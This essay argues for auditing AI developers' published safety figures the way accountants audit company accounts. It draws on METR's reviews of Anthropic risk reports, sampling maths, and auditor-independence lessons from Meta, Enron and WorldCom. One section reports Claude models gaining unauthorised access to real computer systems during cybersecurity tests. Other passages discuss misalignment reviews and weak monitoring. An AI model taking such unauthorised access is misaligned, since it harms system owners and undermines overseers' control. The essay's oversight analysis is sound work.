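In May 2026 METR found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR considered a staff survey used as evidence too small and its questions too coarse and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. The section also did not address the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating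 it completely.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with the section's conclusion but found it inadequately supported, even after taking Anthropic's planned changes into account. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A weak argument is a problem even when its conclusion is correct, because a developer may use the same argument for its next model before outsiders have had time to test that model.

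The October 2026 review also accepted Anthropic's rating but not all the reasons for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have formed too favourable a view, even if every sentence in it was true.

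How long a low risk rating lasts depends on the reason for it. A good safeguard may also work for the next model, but limits on capabilities disappear as models improve.

Two weeks later METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much wider access, including extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer's duties depend on such thresholds, so it can agree with a reviewer about the overall risk and still disagree about what it must do.

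### How a financial audit reaches an opinion

METR judged both whether Anthropic's conclusions were right and how well the evidence supported them. A financial auditor's opinion is narrower. It covers whether the accounts follow the accounting rules in all material respects, not whether the company is a good investment.

To answer it, the auditor divides the accounts into separate assertions. An entry of $10 million for sales asserts that the sales happened, that none are missing, that the amounts are right and that they belong to this year. Any of these can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own test. An auditor could divide a safety metric in the same way, much as Anthropic already numbers the claims in its August report, and then follow the other steps of a financial audit. This mapping is a proposed adaptation:

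| Step | In company accounts | In a system card |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the assertions | Sales are real, complete, accurate and in the right year | Graded answers are real, complete, accurate and from the stated model version |
| Set materiality | Find the error that would change an investor's decision | Find the error that would change a customer's or regulator's decision |
| Examine internal controls | Check who can approve and record a payment | Check who can change a grader or leave out a run |
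| Take a sample | Compare some invoices with delivery records | Regrade some transcripts |
| State scope limits | Name the records the auditor could not obtain | Name the tests, languages or safeguards the auditor could not examine |
| Give an opinion | Say whether the accounts are fairly stated | Say whether the published figures are fairly stated |

Materiality needs the most adjustment. Financial auditors often start from about 5 percent of pre-tax profit. Claude Fable 5.1's harmless response rate on the API was 94.67 percent, and 5 percent of that would be 4.7 points, almost as large as the failure rate of 5.33 percent. An auditor of safety metrics should therefore compare errors with the failure rate. An error of half a point would change the API failure rate by about a tenth but would more than double the 0.47 percent rate on claude.ai. Even a tiny error would be material if it moved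 a model across a danger threshold, just as US securities regulators may treat a small error as material if it turns a loss into a profit.

Controls matter because auditors rarely check every entry. A company might require one employee to approve a payment and another to record it. The auditor would then follow a few payments from start to finish to see whether staff obey the rule. At an AI developer, people who want to release a model should not be able to rerun a poor test or change its grader without leaving a record. Having a second person check the settings before each test might also have caught OpenAI's misconfigured health test. If the controls work, the auditor can test fewer individual results.

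The auditor then chooses among four kinds of opinion:

| Opinion | Reason for it | Possible example in a system card |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The auditor has enough evidence and finds no material error | Every audited score matches the records |
| Qualified | A material problem affects only one part | The developer has deleted the transcripts for one test |
| Adverse | Material errors affect the whole report | The developer left out its worst runs throughout |
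| Disclaimer | The auditor has too little evidence to judge the report as a whole | The developer refuses access to its test logs |

METR's May 2026 verdict does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because a risk report is an argument as well as a set of figures. If a company's records are sparse, a financial auditor can gather evidence elsewhere and still give an unqualified opinion. But a gap in a published argument is still a defect even after the reviewer has filled it from other sources.

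Opinions also differ in how much work supports them. After an audit or an examination, accountants give reasonable assurance, a positive opinion that the figures are fairly stated. In a review, they mostly ask questions and compare figures, and report only that they found nothing to suggest a material error. The paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels for AI. The first covers time-limited audits of particular systems, with limited access. At the fourth, auditors verify claims continuously, using methods that would withstand deliberate deception, which the paper describes as good enough for international treaties. It recommends the first level as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Jurkovic and colleagues relied on one internal document, so their review belongs near the bottom of such a scale, even if their reasoning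 is sound.

Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. This objection is strong against an audit opinion on a rating such as "low", but weaker against one on a refusal rate that the developer has defined precisely. Professional standards likewise let accountants examine a figure for the public only against suitable criteria that the public can see. An accounting firm could not properly give such an opinion on the error margins in Anthropic's system card until Anthropic said what they mean.

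### How many transcripts to regrade

Suppose a share *e* of a developer's transcripts carry the wrong grade. A random sample of *n* transcripts will contain none of them with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*).

If 1 percent of the grades are wrong, the auditor must regrade *n* = 299 transcripts. The size of the full set hardly matters, since the auditor needs a sample of 299 for a hundred million transcripts and about 286 for 3,600.

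If the auditor finds no errors in the sample, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of all the grades are wrong. If they find one error, they need to extend the sample to about 473 transcripts and find no others to reach the same conclusion. The calculation assumes that the auditor always recognises a wrong grade. An auditor who recognises only 80 percent of them needs 373 transcripts for the original 95 percent chance of finding one.

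A 1 percent grading error matters more when the reported failure rate is low. Suppose 1 percent of Fable 5.1's answers were harmful ones that the grader had passed. Its failure rate on the API would rise from 5.3 to 6.3 percent, but the rate on claude.ai would triple, from about 0.5 to 1.5 percent. The auditor would have to regrade 2,995 transcripts to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one wrong grade if one in 1,000 were wrong.

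An auditor can save work by grouping the transcripts by the grade Anthropic gave them. If Anthropic graded about 3,600 answers on the API, it counted only about 190 as harmful. The auditor could regrade all of those, then regrade a sample of the rest to look for harmful answers that Anthropic missed.

Sampling a set of records cannot reveal problems in records missing from that set. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR in August when they found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Preparing records for an outsider thus revealed an incident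 that no sample of the original 141,000 transcripts could have included.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Anthropic used Claude to review those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Random sampling would be useless for events this rare. If each incident occupied one transcript, a sample of 300 would have about a 1 in 400,000 chance of including any of them. An auditor would do better to test the search itself, for instance by planting transcripts of staged incidents. The search did find all four known incidents again, but at 95 percent confidence, that result is compatible with a search that misses about half of such incidents.

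### An accounting firm checks Meta's figures

Accountants have already examined safety figures at a technology company. Meta regularly publishes figures on how it enforces its content rules on Facebook and Instagram, and it hired EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, to examine those for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded that Meta had fairly stated the calculation of the metrics and that its internal controls were suitably designed and working, a result Meta announced in May 2022. An AI developer could commission a similar examination of a refusal rate without first settling how to measure the risk of catastrophe.

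EY's conclusion was about the calculations, which followed Meta's own definitions. One of the metrics, the proactive rate, takes the rule-breaking posts Meta acted on and gives the share it found before any user reported them. For hate speech on Facebook, the rate was about 97 percent in 2021. That year the former employee Frances Haugen released internal documents, including an estimate that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of hate speech. Both figures could be right. Suppose people publish 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 40, having found 39 of them before anyone complained. An accountant would confirm a proactive rate of 97.5 percent, although 960 of the posts are still online.

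Meta responded that people should look at prevalence, its estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Prevalence is a better measure of exposure, but a low figure can still be too reassuring. For the third quarter of 2021, Meta estimated that bullying and harassment accounted for 5 to 6 of every 10,000 views on Instagram. If the rate were 5 in 10,000 and these views were spread randomly, someone who looks at 300 posts a day, or 2,100 a week, would have a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one post with bullying or harassment each week. The estimate also excluded cases that Meta could recognise as bullying only if the victim reported them.

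Surveys can pick up harm that such metrics leave out. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, told the US Senate in 2023 that about one in eight Instagram users under 16 had said in a survey that they received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Respondents may misremember or interpret a question differently, but they can describe private messages that a count of public posts would miss.

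The harmless response rate has a similar limit because Anthropic tests only single requests. An accountant could confirm the 94.67 percent figure even if long conversations harmed users. The accountant's report should therefore state, alongside the opinion, which uses the metric does not cover.

### Who pays, who publishes and who can end the review

Meta chose EY, paid it and defined the metrics. Companies have long hired their financial auditors too, and the Enron case showed how badly this can go wrong. Arthur Andersen had plenty of access to Enron. It had taken over much of the company's internal auditing, and its staff worked in Enron's building. But it also risked losing a client that paid it $52 million in 2000, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. In 2001, after Enron complained about an Andersen specialist who had objected to some of its accounting, Andersen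 took him off Enron matters.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. It also gave a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, the power to hire, pay and oversee the auditor. The experiments on auditor selection and the pollution audits in Gujarat support taking the choice of auditor away from the people whose figures are under review.

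METR takes no cash payment from AI developers, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, still considers it far too dependent on them. METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise cost a lot of money. It has only about 35 employees to examine Anthropic, which has thousands, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Testers need to run the models, so free use is less of a temptation than a fee they could spend on anything, though losing it would harm METR's work. The small staff seriously limits a search for rare incidents, but it would not prevent METR from regrading 300 transcripts. The threat of losing access is harder to address, because it could influence a reviewer without anyone mentioning it.

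Anthropic has also had varying degrees of control over what METR publishes. For example, when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version.

| METR's work | Non-public information | Anthropic's control over the text | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers and an interview | Review under a non-disclosure agreement | No changes by Anthropic |
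| Review of the Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Unredacted report and answers to questions | Veto and redaction | METR made one minor issue less specific |
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September 2026 | Results of 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Editing | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Internal risk report only | Veto and redaction | No redactions, minor changes in wording |
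| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Much wider access | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the last row, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it made redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list important evidence that it could not discuss. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, much as shareholders trust an auditor whose working papers are private. Trusting that judgement is harder here because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

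A reviewer can at least tell the public whether redactions affected its conclusions, with almost no extra work and without revealing secrets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, no company redacted additional information important to the report's conclusions.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, and the company cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

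Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It has engaged Accenture, a consulting firm with which it has a commercial partnership to bring Claude to business customers. US rules generally bar financial auditors from having such direct business relationships with their clients.

Financial regulation also makes it harder to dismiss an auditor quietly. A listed US company that changes its auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose any serious disagreements from roughly the previous two years. The former auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI developers would let the public see when they had ended a review and ask why, though it would not stop them from ending one.

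### The case for internal auditors

Internal auditors, who are employees that test a company's records and controls, could do some of the checking before an outsider arrives. They should report to a committee of the board, because managers might discourage them from finding faults in management's work. In 2002 WorldCom's internal auditors discovered that the telephone company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments, which made its profits look larger. The company's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed this. The internal auditors took the problem to the board's audit committee.

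Archival evidence also suggests that internal audit helps. In *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (2009), Prawitt, Smith and Wood found that companies with better internal auditors had less extreme unexplained accruals, which are a noisy sign of manipulation when they are extreme. The finding doesn't prove that better auditors reduce manipulation, because well-run companies may both hire good auditors and report honestly.

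Anthropic has staff review its risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was released with an internal review and an outside review by METR, which had read a draft of the internal one before reaching its own verdict. A permanent internal audit team could also keep a complete list of test runs, regrade samples before publication and assemble records for outside reviewers, who would then check part of its work instead of repeating all of it. Internal staff can read secrets that a company would not show an outsider, and they are there all year. But their employer controls their careers and what they publish, so they can't replace outside reviewers.

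The largest private developers may soon have to strengthen their auditing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the form a company uses to register shares for public sale. A listed company must have an audit committee of independent directors, and the New York Stock Exchange also requires an internal audit team. These rules concern financial reporting, but a board could also make the audit committee responsible for safety figures.

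### Cost, security and scarce expertise

Developers may object that audits cost too much and delay releases. Regrading 300 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, a trivial amount for a large developer. Reviewing a whole risk report takes much longer. METR's 2025 review began on 20 August and came out on 28 October, while Anthropic published two system cards within three weeks in September 2026. An auditor could keep up by examining a developer's controls once a year and checking only a few figures from each new card. Smaller developers could be audited less extensively, just as the state laws require less of them.

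Security is a more difficult objection, since every additional person with access could leak a secret or be hacked. METR's staff at Anthropic work in its offices and on its equipment, so Anthropic can log their access and keep sensitive files on its own systems. But someone also needs to check the auditor. In the United States, financial auditors must keep their working papers for seven years, which lets inspectors see what they tested. Illinois will let AI developers forbid auditors from taking notes or making copies. If developers forbade both, an inspector could not tell a careful audit from a careless one. A compromise would be to keep the working papers in sealed storage on the developer's premises and let only the auditor and a government inspector open them.

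The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Many people who understand advanced models well enough to audit them have worked for a developer or might want to. Financial auditors can also be tempted by jobs at the companies they audit, and US law bars a firm from auditing a listed company for a year if one of its auditors moves straight into a top financial job there. An equally strict rule for AI audits could leave developers with nobody qualified to audit them.

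Dividing the work between accountants and AI specialists would make better use of the few specialists available. Accountants already rely on outside specialists, such as actuaries who estimate a company's pension costs. In an audit of safety metrics, accountants could check that the records are complete, recount the grades and confirm which model version the developer tested. AI specialists would then have more time to judge whether the grader was accurate and whether the test measured the danger it was named for.
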